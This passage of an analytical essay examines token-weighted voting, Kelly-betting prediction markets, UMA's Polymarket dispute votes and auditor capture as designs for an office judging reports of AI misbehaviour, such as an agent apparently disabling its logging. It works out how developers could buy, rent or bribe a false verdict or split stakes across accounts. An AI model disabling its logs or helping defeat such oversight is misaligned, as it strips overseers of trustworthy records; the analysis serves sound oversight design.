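In this example, the voter with most of the money is less accurate than the others, but token weighting can also do worse than equal weighting when that voter is more accurate. With the same holdings, token weighting beats equal weighting only if the large holder's variance is below 0.38, meaning that voter is at least 2.6 times as precise as the others. The token weights are ideal only if the large holder is eight times as precise. Tsoukalas and Falk prove that when all voters are equally precise, equal weights are always at least as good as token weights, and that their advantage grows as holdings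 become more unequal.

They also examined two truthful voters with error variances of 1 and 2.25. Token weighting was more accurate than equal weighting only when the better-informed voter held between half and about 90% of the tokens. This range covers roughly 40% of the possible divisions, and token weighting's advantage within it was usually smaller than its disadvantage elsewhere. Averaged over all divisions, token weighting's error variance exceeded the best possible by about 0.15, compared with 0.10 for equal weighting. This average treats every division as equally likely, but real networks are often extremely concentrated, as Bittensor's records show. At the extremes, token weighting is less accurate than equal weighting even if the richer voter is better informed.

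### Voters who correct the weights themselves

Voters may misreport their beliefs. In the model, everyone gains when the average is accurate, so a strategic small holder who has good information and knows the platform gives it too little weight will exaggerate. A strategic large holder with poor information will stay close to the prior. Tsoukalas and Falk prove that if every voter is fully strategic, the platform reaches the best possible accuracy under either token weights or equal weights, because voters adjust their reports to compensate for the weights.

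In the example, each small holder should have a weight of 0.44 but has only 0.1, so each must exaggerate its signal's distance from an agreed reference point about 4.4 times. The large holder should have 0.11 but has 0.8, so it must shrink that distance to about 0.14 of its true size. Suppose the three are reporting the severity of an incident on a ten-point scale, with a reference point of 5. The large holder's signal is 4, and both small holders' signals are 7. If they all report truthfully, the token-weighted average is 4.6, but the best estimate is 6.7. To reach it, the large holder must report 4.9 and the small holders must each report 13.9, which the scale doesn't allow.

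A yes/no report leaves even less room for adjustment, since nobody can say "the AI misbehaved" 4.4 times as strongly. Tsoukalas and Falk acknowledge that their model suits numerical estimates better than yes/no questions. A large holder who knows that others are better informed could still abstain. In the logging example, A and B are the wealthiest of the five reporters. If both abstained, C, D and E would have equal votes and be right 92.8% of the time, compared with 60% when A decides alone. But A and B would have to recognise that they were the weak judges and give up their combined 85% of the vote.

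The correction also fails if even one voter reports truthfully, because the others then can't reach the best possible accuracy. In the three-voter example, the harm depends on which voter is truthful. If the other two respond as well as they can, the error variance is 0.66 when the truthful voter is a small holder, about the same as with equal weights, and 2.58 when it is the large holder.

To correct the weights, voters must also know how precise the others are and which of them are truthful, which is a lot to know about strangers. A platform that had this information could set better weights itself and let everybody report honestly, which would leave it with usable records. A small holder who reports 13.9 after seeing 7 makes the average more accurate, but anyone who later checks that report against the facts will conclude that the holder is very inaccurate.

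### Do large holders try harder?

The voters' precision has been fixed so far, but Tsoukalas and Falk also let strategic voters work to improve their signals before voting. This version is closer to the skin-in-the-game argument, and larger holders do make more effort in it. For the cost functions solved in the paper, two voters who start out equally precise end up with precisions proportional to the square roots of their holdings, so a voter with eight times the other's tokens becomes about 2.8 times as precise.

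However, a large holder tries harder because it owns a larger share of the tokens, whose value rises with accuracy, not because it has more votes. It would make the same effort if the platform counted every vote equally. A platform that wants this effort therefore has reason to give people a share in its success, but not to sell them influence.

Each voter also makes less effort than a central planner would ask for, because they do all the work of finding out more but receive only part of the benefit. With three equally precise voters, a diffuse prior and research easy enough that all of them do some, the paper's formulas give an error variance 32% above the planner's if each voter holds a third of the tokens, and 40% above it if they hold 80%, 10% and 10%. The error is larger with unequal holdings because the large holder's extra work does not make up for what the small holders no longer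 do.

If voters differ in precision, some inequality can help, provided the more precise voters hold more tokens. The ideal holdings are proportional to the cube of each voter's precision, so someone twice as precise should hold eight times as much, but nobody hands out tokens on that basis. When Tsoukalas and Falk drew random holdings for 20 voters of differing precision, the chance that an unequal division beat an equal one fell from about 50% to about 20% as inequality rose.

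*Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026) studies an alternative for blockchains governed by elected representatives, in which a representative's effort, instead of wealth, determines both voting weight and pay. This does not remove the free-rider problem. If the pay budget is fixed and costs rise in proportion to effort, then as the committee grows, it eventually does no better than a decision based on the prior alone.

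Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about wealth. In the paper's model, traders bet on an event and can first pay to learn more about it. Rich traders have more money to protect, so they learn more, and their larger bets also move the price further. A few of them can therefore pull the price towards the truth even if many other traders are biased. Siemroth concludes that institutions should give larger stakes more weight, unless people with larger stakes tend to start out with less accurate beliefs.

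The two papers disagree less than it seems. Suppose the three voters start out equally precise, put in the effort that Tsoukalas and Falk predict for holdings of 80%, 10% and 10%, and then report truthfully. If each small holder's final variance is 1, the large holder's is 0.35. Token weighting then gives an error variance of 0.246, compared with 0.262 for equal weighting. So wealth can be a useful weight when large holders work harder and are otherwise no different from small holders, but even then the gain is small.

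In Siemroth's model, traders with extreme opinions don't pay for information, because they don't expect it to change their minds. Similarly, an investor who is certain that a developer's models are safe may see no point in checking the logs for misbehaviour, even with a fortune at stake.

### Holders who profit from a wrong verdict

Every result in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* assumes that all token holders profit from accuracy, though they differ in how much they know and how much they own. Tsoukalas and Falk chose this assumption to find out what accuracy incentives can achieve by themselves. It will often be false for reports of AI misbehaviour.

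The fund in the logging case loses $500,000 on its shares in the developer if the judges uphold the accusation. Suppose it also owns 10% of a reporting network worth $20 million, and that one wrong verdict lowers the network's value by 1%. The fund's share of that loss is $20,000. If the agent did disable its logging, the fund is therefore $480,000 better off if the verdict is wrong.

This conflict of interest changes what the other results imply. The fund still has the strongest incentive to find out what happened, but it would use the knowledge to decide how hard to fight the accusation. Its strategic skill also no longer corrects the average. Equal weights do not solve this problem, but they limit the damage any one conflicted holder can do without a Sybil attack. To restore the assumption, the network would have to be worth far more to its holders than the cases it judges, or bar people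 with exposure to a case from voting on it.

### Betting markets, where wealth can follow accuracy

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 30%. People with more money have more influence here too, but when they are wrong they lose money, and with it some of their influence.

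How much influence wealth gives people depends on how they bet. The Kelly rule, a standard formula among gamblers and investors, maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth. Someone who believes the probability is *p* and sees a lower price *m* should spend a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of their wealth on the contract. If *p* is below *m*, they should spend a fraction (*m* − *p*)/*m* on the opposite outcome.

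Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens when everyone follows this rule and nobody tries to influence the price. If *w*ᵢ is each bettor's share of the total wealth, the price that balances purchases and sales is

*m* = sum of *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

This is the same kind of weighted average as in token-weighted voting. The difference is what happens once the outcome is known:

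new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ/*m* if the event happened, or *w*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)/(1 − *m*) if it did not

Suppose one reporter has 80% of the wealth and thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent misbehaved. Another has 20% of the wealth and puts the chance at 70%. The price is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30. The poorer reporter spends 57% of its money on "misbehaved", and the richer one spends a third of its money on "did not". If investigators find misbehaviour, the richer reporter's share of the wealth falls to 53% and the poorer one's rises to 47%. If each reporter gives the same probability in the next case as in this one, the price will be 0.43.

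This update is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. It treats a bettor's share of the wealth as the probability that this bettor is the one to believe, and each resolved case as evidence. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 50%. As wealth moved between the bettors, the price closely tracked how often the event had happened so far.

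The market also has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. It uses the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which charges a forecaster −ln(the probability given to what actually happened). Someone who said 90% loses 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong. For every bettor *i*, after any number of cases,

market's total loss ≤ bettor *i*'s total loss + ln(1/*w*ᵢ)

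where *w*ᵢ is the bettor's starting share. The proof is short. A bettor's current share equals the starting share multiplied by *e* raised to the power (market's loss − bettor's loss), and no share can exceed 1.

If the best reporter starts with 0.1% of the wealth, the market's total loss can exceed that reporter's by at most ln 1,000, or 6.9. Over 1,000 cases, that is less than 0.007 per case. *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* has no comparable bound, because voters' holdings in its model do not change after a bad vote.

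### How many cases it takes

A bound of 6.9 is small over 1,000 cases but large over ten. Suppose the reporter with 0.1% of the wealth gives 90% to the likelier answer and is right 90% of the time. A single rival owns everything else and always says 50%. Relative to the rival, the reporter's wealth is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 after a correct forecast and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 after a wrong one. The average growth in the logarithm of that ratio is

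0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368 per case

The rival starts with 999 times as much money. Since ln 999 is 6.91, the reporter needs about 6.91/0.368 ≈ 19 resolved cases to draw level. Less accurate reporters need many more:

| Confidence and accuracy of the reporter | Resolved cases to draw level |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 |
| 80% | 36 |
| 70% | 84 |
| 60% | 343 |

These figures leave out luck. Each forecast the reporter gets wrong instead of right divides their relative wealth by nine. If they made four errors in 19 cases instead of the usual two, they would have only about 1% of the money. The chance of at least four errors is 11%.

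A rival who always says 50% is also easy to beat when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose instead that the AI misbehaves in 8.2% of cases, the rate in the UK AI Security Institute's runs, and the rival says 8.2% every time. A reporter who is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI misbehaved, should say about 26% after seeing signs of misbehaviour and about 2% otherwise. That reporter would need around 113 resolved cases to catch up with the rival. If 20 cases were resolved each month, this would take about six months for a reporter who bet on every case, and more than nine years for one who bet on a single case a month.

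The guarantee also depends on how people bet. Many bettors reduce their risk by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, and the price then weights each belief by wealth times that fraction. If two equally rich reporters disagree and one bets a fifth of the Kelly amount while the other bets all of it, the cautious one has a sixth of their combined weight. When all 100 simulated bettors were this cautious, the price stayed volatile and behaved as if older cases gradually counted for less. Beygelzimer and colleagues add that a Kelly bettor can take money from people who have better forecasts but bet badly. An excellent investigator who bets badly would therefore lose influence in such a market.

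### Earned and imported wealth

Wealth is a sign of accuracy to the extent that its owner won it by being accurate on similar questions. A large balance may also come from other sources, and a market price doesn't reflect the source.

The most obvious exception is outside money. The guarantee assumes that wealth moves only between bettors, so it fails when someone deposits new money. In the 19-case example, the accurate reporter needs nearly two more resolved cases to offset each doubling of the rival's money. A rival that uses outside funds to double its balance every two cases can therefore stay roughly level for as long as the funds last, without making a useful forecast. Those funds might come from selling software, buying a token early or an inheritance, none of which is evidence of skill at judging AI incidents.

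Polymarket, the largest prediction market by trading volume, accepts outside money. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analysed about 1.14 billion transaction records from more than 3.1 million of its wallets and found that the top 1% accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. Only three of the 100 wallets that traded the most money were among the 100 that traded on the most events. According to the paper, its findings on large stakes do not show that individual traders were better informed.

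Profits should be a better sign of accuracy than deposits, but they also reflect a lot of luck. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram describes a study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion in trading from 2023 to 2025. About 3% of accounts made persistent profits, and their trades accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The study used a statistical test to separate skill from luck. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that 3.14% of the study's accounts were skilled winners, while another 29% made money without passing the test. These lucky winners took 69% of all gains. According to TodayOnChain's *Skilled Polymarket traders are a 3% minority*, only 12% of the top earners were in the skilled group.

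So weighting traders by their raw winnings would give most of the influence to people who may just have been lucky. The 3.14% figure is also weak evidence by itself, because a test with a 5% threshold can pass up to 5% of unskilled accounts by chance. Stronger evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed did so again in a separate sample. But *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), a study of 588 million Polymarket trades, reports only modest persistence in performance from month to month and cautions that this may come from how the sample was selected, not from skill.

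Akey and colleagues also found that successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders took whatever price was available. Some winnings may reflect skill at trading more than skill at judging events. Forecasting skill can also be narrow. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) points out that earlier studies of Polymarket did not distinguish between profits made by predicting whether an event would happen and profits made by predicting when. Someone who got rich by forecasting the release dates of AI models has not shown that they can tell whether a failure was caused by deliberate sabotage or a full disk.

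Experience may be a better sign of accuracy than wealth. On Kalshi, another large prediction market, casual traders' bets on the 2024 election leaned towards their home area's party by about seven percentage points, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). Traders with more than 100 trades, who set the prices, showed no such lean. This could be because people learn or because biased traders lose money and leave. Both processes need many resolved questions.

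Hedging is harder to detect than luck. Suppose there is a market on the logging case, and the other reporters have $1 million between them and follow the Kelly rule. They all believe there is a 30% chance that the judges will uphold the accusation. The fund believes this too, but it would lose $500,000 on its shares if the accusation were upheld, so it buys 500,000 contracts as insurance. The others will sell that many only if the price rises to about 42 cents, which implies a probability of 42% even though everyone still believes 30%.

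The fund pays about $211,000 for contracts it estimates are worth $150,000. It can therefore expect to lose $61,000, along with some of its influence on later cases, although its forecast was as good as anyone's. It is also betting on a verdict it hopes will not happen. An observer who knew about its shares might take the bet as a damaging admission, while one who didn't might take it as the opinion of a well-informed trader.

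In a busy market, other traders may correct such distortions. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes research in which attempts to push a price away from the truth made it more accurate by attracting informed traders who profited from correcting it. But on Manifold, a play-money market, randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, and the effect was larger where there were fewer traders and less volume. A market on whether one company's agent switched off its logs would probably have very few traders, most of them with some connection to the case.

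Play money keeps outside wealth from counting. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, argues from an experiment more than 20 years ago that markets do not need real money to predict well. *Crowds Believe in You* cites evidence that play-money markets forecast sports about as well as real-money ones, though real money helped on some other events. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that polls, which involve no betting, identify elite forecasters as well as markets do.

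A reporting office could give every reporter the same number of points, let them bet on cases that it will later investigate, and forbid anyone to buy more. A reporter's balance would then be a kind of track record, though luck and betting style would still affect it. But if every new account came with free points, one person could open many accounts to collect them (a Sybil attack), and charging for the points would let people buy influence again. The office would have to verify reporters' identities or give new accounts no weight until they had won some points.

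## How money can buy or capture the verdict

Even if a reporting office verifies identities, money can help people get the verdict they want in three ways. In a plutocracy, rich holders decide case after case because they hold most of the votes, as a few wallets do on Bittensor. In a purchase, someone buys votes to win one verdict and may sell them afterwards. In capture, the people being judged influence the judges, for example by employing them, and may not need any votes.

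All three could happen in the logging case. The fund might decide the case because it is the network's largest token holder. The developer might buy tokens the day after the accusation. The investigator might go easy on the developer in the hope of another contract. A limit on votes per person could help with the first two problems but not the third.

### The price of a false verdict

Suppose honest voters cast *H* tokens against the attacker, and a side needs a share *t* of the vote to win. The attacker then needs

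*N* = *H* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

tokens. For a simple majority this is just over *H*, and for a 65% threshold it is 1.86 × *H*. If the attacker buys the tokens at an average price *P* and later sells them at *R*, the attack pays when the gain *G* from the false verdict satisfies

*G* > *N* × (*P* − *R*)

An attacker who might lose the vote should multiply *G* by the chance of winning and add the expected slashing to the cost. Slashing does not deter an attacker who is sure to win, because the software then takes money from the honest minority.

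The cost of buying a verdict with tokens depends heavily on the price at which the attacker can resell them. An attacker who buys ten million tokens at $1 and sells them at 95 cents loses only $500,000. Defenders of token voting reply that a corrupt verdict would wreck the token's price and the attacker's investment with it. That is plausible if everyone can see that the verdict is false. If the evidence is inconclusive, such as a log with a forty-minute gap, the price may barely move.

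UMA, a network whose token holders settle disputed bets, offers a realistic example of what buying a verdict could cost. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's (Devor, 2026), reported that in May 2026 UMA's token traded at 51 cents and all the tokens together were worth about $46 million. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported in 2025 that the ten largest voters held 6.5 million tokens, about 30% of an average vote, which implies that around 22 million tokens take part. A verdict needs 65% of the vote, so if all 22 million opposed the attacker, the attacker would need 41 million tokens, worth $21 million at the May price.

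Suppose a network of this size judged AI incidents, and a developer worth $2 billion expected an adverse finding to lower its value by 5%. Avoiding the finding would be worth $100 million to the developer's owners. If they bought 45% of the tokens to do so, they would still gain $79 million even if the tokens then became worthless. Buying that many tokens would certainly drive up the price, but the average price would have to rise almost fivefold before the attack became unprofitable.

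The same formula gives the market value a network needs to deter an attack. If a false verdict reliably destroyed 80% of the token's price, the attacker would lose 36% of the network's market value, so the network would have to be worth about $276 million to deter this developer. If a developer worth $500 billion feared a 1% fall, it would have $5 billion at stake, and the network would have to be worth almost $14 billion.

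Attackers may be able to rent votes instead of buying tokens, so the price of a token is not a safe estimate of the price of its vote. UMA.rocks, a service that collects other people's UMA votes, advertised a yield of 21.12% a year to holders who delegated their votes to it, according to Cross's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. At that rate, renting the votes of 41 million tokens for a week would cost about $84,000, and the owners would bear any fall in the tokens' price. Nobody has shown that so many votes are for rent, and part of the yield may be rewards that the tokens earn anyway.

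*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe that can cost the attacker nothing. Suppose voters earn $1 if they agree with the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker promises $1.10 to anyone who votes "no misbehaviour" and ends up in the minority. That vote now earns $1 if it wins and $1.10 if it loses, while an honest vote earns nothing in the first case and $1 in the second. Every voter does better by accepting the offer, whatever the others do. If they all accept, "no misbehaviour" wins and the attacker pays nothing, though the attacker must have enough money to make the promise believable.

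### How UMA settles a disputed bet

Polymarket, the prediction market described in the previous section, sends its disputed contracts to UMA. These cases concern wars, elections and company announcements rather than AI, but they resemble AI incident reports in one important respect: the voters often have money riding on the answer. The procedure works as follows:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond.
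2. Others have between two hours and two days to dispute it. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the verdict.
3. After a second dispute, the question goes to UMA's token holders, who vote over 48 to 96 hours. Each token counts as one vote.
4. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners.

Most contracts never reach a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of UMA proposals are disputed, and Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had triggered a vote in the past twelve months. Even so, token holders' votes settled 230 contracts in April 2026, with a total trading volume above $1 billion, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*.

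UMA's designers want the votes needed to corrupt a verdict to cost more than anyone could earn from corrupting it. An attacker can win only as much as other traders have staked on the opposite outcome. Critics often compare the total value of UMA's token with a contract's trading volume, such as $95 million against $242 million for a 2025 contract on whether President Zelenskyy wore a suit. This overstates the danger, because volume counts the same dollar every time it changes hands. However, no mechanism makes the token's value rise with the bets it has to protect. Its total value fell from $95 million to $46 million while the number of disputes grew quickly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns of a possible spiral in which successful attacks lower the token's price and make the next attack cheaper.

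### The Ukraine minerals contract

The best-known accusation of vote manipulation dates from March 2025. A Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's mineral deal before April, and UMA's voters settled it as "Yes" although no deal was in place. Jakobson, in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, called the resolution premature. Press reports at the time attributed about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes, to a single holder. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on secure settlement, cites a report by The Block that Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" governance attack.

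The verdict seems to have been wrong, but it is a poor example of a bought verdict. Five million tokens would have cost $2.55 million even at the much lower price of May 2026, and the reported trading gains from the vote were small. Buying that many tokens for so little profit would make little sense unless the buyer could resell them at nearly the same price. A holder who already owned the tokens could have used them for almost nothing, but that would be an example of plutocracy rather than a purchase.

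A quarter of the votes is also well short of 65%, so if that threshold applied, the holder needed more than half of the remaining votes. Some of those voters may have thought that Ukraine had agreed. But voters lose money if they end up in the minority, and *SoK* suggests that they may therefore be afraid to vote for the truth once a very large holder has visibly backed the wrong answer. DL News saw a conversation in which a UMA token holder admitted voting for an outcome they believed was wrong. A rich holder can therefore decide a case without a majority if the other voters expect that holder to win.

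### Nine wallets and voters who bet

*The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation of UMA published in May 2026, reports that nothing prevents token holders from voting on their own bets. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) gives the investigation's main figures. At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a bet on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

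*Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, a Bloomberg investigation by Nicole and Pogkas, covered three years of votes and found that nine wallets had cast about half of all the tokens. Cross quotes its finding that these wallets "essentially always voted together and for the winning position". If a bloc has half the votes and the threshold is 65%, no answer can win without it. However, winning this consistently doesn't show that the bloc forced the outcomes. The nine wallets would have the same record if they voted for the obvious answer in easy cases, or if they had one owner.

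Devor took a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet, and every such voter supported the outcome that would pay them. That share is much higher than the Journal's one in five, perhaps because the two newspapers linked wallets to bettors in different ways.

People normally bet on what they believe, so honest voters would usually vote the way they had bet. But because these contracts were disputed, some bettors should have concluded that they had lost. If that had happened in even 10% of disputes, the chance of finding no example in 36 would be about 2%. The bets therefore probably influenced some of the votes, or at least how the voters read the evidence.

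Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, replied that the conflicted votes "were meaningless to the final resolution". This may well be true of the votes that Devor found, but voters may also have bet from wallets that nobody has linked to them. Polymarket said that slashing gives voters a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. But the software slashes voters for being in the minority, so this works only if the majority is honest.

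A prominent voter known as Scout openly defended voting on contracts while holding a position in them. Scout told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". UMA.rocks removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Domer, a professional trader whom Cross quotes, said that UMA.rocks had by then become the most influential voter on UMA and that Polymarket traders with bets on the disputed markets made its decisions.

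Polymarket and Risk Labs, the team behind UMA, said in 2025 that they would improve or replace the process. By June 2026 the project was on pause. Eigen Labs, which was helping with it, told Bloomberg that Polymarket had been focusing on expanding its markets. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the settlement process is open to manipulation. By early December, it seems the court had not ruled and UMA had not been replaced.

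### Bad judges or bad questions?

Many of the disputes would have been hard for honest judges too. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a contract that required a "permanent" end to hostilities, when the United States and Iran had announced only an interim agreement. *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes a dispute over whether Polymarket's own American platform had launched, after the company had opened it to a small group of testers. A "wrong" verdict in such a case may only mean that the losers read the contract differently.

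UMA's defenders assume that voters will naturally agree on the truth. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) disputes this for contested cases. If neither the facts nor the rules single out an answer, voters might try to agree on what is fair, but fairness is often what the two sides disagree about. Voters may then find it easiest to agree on the vote they expect from the largest holder.

Whoever interprets the question can also influence the result. In March 2026, traders on Polymarket bet about $12 million on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media, which often reports such calls, never confirmed it. A voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "Yes" vote, and the market's estimate for "Yes" rose to 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched to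 "No", and it won. Devor found two voters who had bet on "No" and voted for it, but Polymarket's statement seems to have mattered far more than their votes.

A similar dispute arose over a Polymarket contract on whether Strategy, a company formerly called MicroStrategy that owns a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, and the price of "Yes" rose to 81 cents. The written rule mentioned only the sale, but Polymarket then added that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the price fell almost to zero. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) notes that Polymarket could not override the token holders who voted on the outcome, but could tell them how to read the rule. The token holders upheld "No". A trader who claimed to have lost $500,000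 argued that the voters had no choice once Polymarket had changed the rules (The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*).

This result can be explained without anyone buying votes. The Strategy dispute was mainly about who had the authority to interpret the contract, and when. The public record on UMA contains strong evidence of concentrated votes and conflicts of interest, and at least one verdict that Polymarket itself rejected as wrong. It contains no proven case of someone buying tokens to win a particular vote.

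AI incident reports could easily have the same problem with wording. The claim that an agent "deliberately disabled its logging" could mean that it wrote down a plan to do so, or that it ran a command it should have known would stop the log. If the office chooses a definition after the evidence arrives, the developer has an incentive to lobby for the narrower one, so the office should settle its definitions before it sees the evidence.

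Kalshi settles its own contracts under rules filed with a federal regulator instead of holding token votes, so nobody can buy a verdict there by buying tokens. But everyone depends on the company's judgement, so its independence matters much more.

### Auditors who work for the firms they audit

In many industries, firms choose and pay their own inspectors, so an inspector who reports problems may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the consequences in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

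Gujarat required these plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The researchers left 240 plants under the usual system, as a control group. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so the plants could not choose.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
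- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

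Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their earlier false reports did not come from a lack of skill. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

More auditors would not have solved the problem. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors caught at most 7 of every 59 violators, or 12%. If five such auditors inspected the same plant and voted, each with an independent 12% chance of reporting a violation, a majority would catch a violator only 1.4% of the time. Neither equal weights nor weights based on agreement among judges help against a bias that all the judges share. Changing who paid the auditors and checking their measurements did work in Gujarat.

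AI developers who choose and pay their own evaluators create the same incentive. The Gujarat figures don't apply directly to AI, because a second engineer can measure pollution again, while an AI incident may be impossible to reproduce. That probably makes the problem worse for AI, since a slanted judgement is harder to catch than an invented reading.

### When the reporter works for the accused

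Employees often know about misbehaviour first, and their employer has more power over them than a client has over an auditor. For example, a developer could dismiss a safety researcher who has been discussing an incident with an outside evaluator.

The developer says the researcher broke its rules on confidential information. The researcher answers that talking to the evaluator was part of the job, and that the developer wanted to keep the incident quiet. Colleagues who hear both accounts may decide not to talk to evaluators.

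Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the dismissal was justified. A company has legitimate reasons to protect confidential information, and employees can break sensible rules while doing useful safety work. But the developer wrote the rules, investigated the alleged violation and decided the penalty. The researcher depended on the developer for income while dealing with an organisation that evaluates it. That dependence is a risk to honest reporting even if the developer's account is correct.

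The risk of losing a job can easily outweigh any reward a reporting office offers. Suppose an employee who earns $400,000 a year thinks that an accurate report carries a 10% chance of dismissal and a year without work. The expected loss is $40,000, far more than a $1,000 reward for accuracy. Requiring the employee to post a bond would make reporting even less attractive. If the employee stayed silent, it would look as if there had been no misbehaviour to report.

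### Caps and square roots

A cap limits how much weight one account can have. Suppose nine wallets each hold about 5.6% of all votes, or half in total, and the network ignores anything above 1% per wallet. If nobody else exceeds the cap, the nine wallets' share of the counted votes falls from 50% to 15%. But owners can get around this cap by splitting their tokens among more wallets, and the same would be true of the cap proposed for Bittensor. If each of the nine owners uses six wallets, every wallet is below the cap and the owners' combined share returns to 50%.

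Square-root weighting reduces the advantage of wealth, since a holder needs a hundred times the tokens for ten times the influence, but it too can be exploited by splitting tokens among accounts. A holder's 100 tokens have a weight of 10 in one account, but 50 when split among 25 accounts with 4 tokens each. In general, *T* tokens split equally among *K* accounts have a total weight of √(*K* × *T*), so splitting multiplies influence by √*K*. Mujaddiq (2026) derives the same factor in *FairWave*, a design for running a blockchain, and finds that logarithmic weights are even easier to exploit.

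Whether square roots make a verdict more expensive to buy depends on how many accounts the attacker can open. Suppose 1,000 honest voters hold 100 tokens each. If weight is proportional to tokens, an attacker needs 100,000 tokens to match them, however many accounts the attacker uses. With square roots, the honest voters have a total weight of 10,000, and matching it costs:

| Attacker's accounts | Tokens needed |
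|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 |

Perfect identity checks make the attack a thousand times more expensive, but without them it costs a tenth of what it did before. Even with good checks, an attacker could cut the cost to a million tokens by recruiting 100 real people to vote as instructed.

A minimum deposit limits how much influence someone can gain by splitting their stake across accounts. *FairWave* allows stakes between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, so someone with 50,000 can open at most ten accounts, which under square-root weights would multiply their influence by 3.2. But a high minimum also excludes reporters with little money. *FairWave* itself makes influence rise faster than stake, so splitting always reduces it. This encourages holders to merge their tokens instead, as in *TRUST*.

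Weighting votes by the square root of spending may also reduce accuracy when voters' identities are certain. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, by Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, compares equal voting with two systems in which people buy votes. Under linear voting, *v* votes cost *v*. Under quadratic voting, they cost *v*², so each voter's influence is the square root of what they spend. Every voter in the model benefits from the right decision, but some are better informed than others.

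For three voters, they prove that neither system can beat equal voting unless the best-informed voter is more accurate than a majority vote of the three. If the voters are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, the majority is right 82.6% of the time, so equal voting is at least as good as either alternative. If they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, and letting the best voter decide would be better.

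Quadratic prices can stop a more accurate voter from outvoting a less accurate one. Suppose two voters are right 90% and 60% of the time, each gains $10 from a correct verdict, and a tie counts as a wrong verdict. The less accurate voter has bought one vote. If the more accurate voter buys two, the chance of a correct verdict rises by 30 percentage points, which is worth $3 to that voter. Two votes cost $2 under linear voting, so the more accurate voter buys them and decides the verdict. Under quadratic voting they cost $4, so the more accurate voter buys none and the less accurate one decides.

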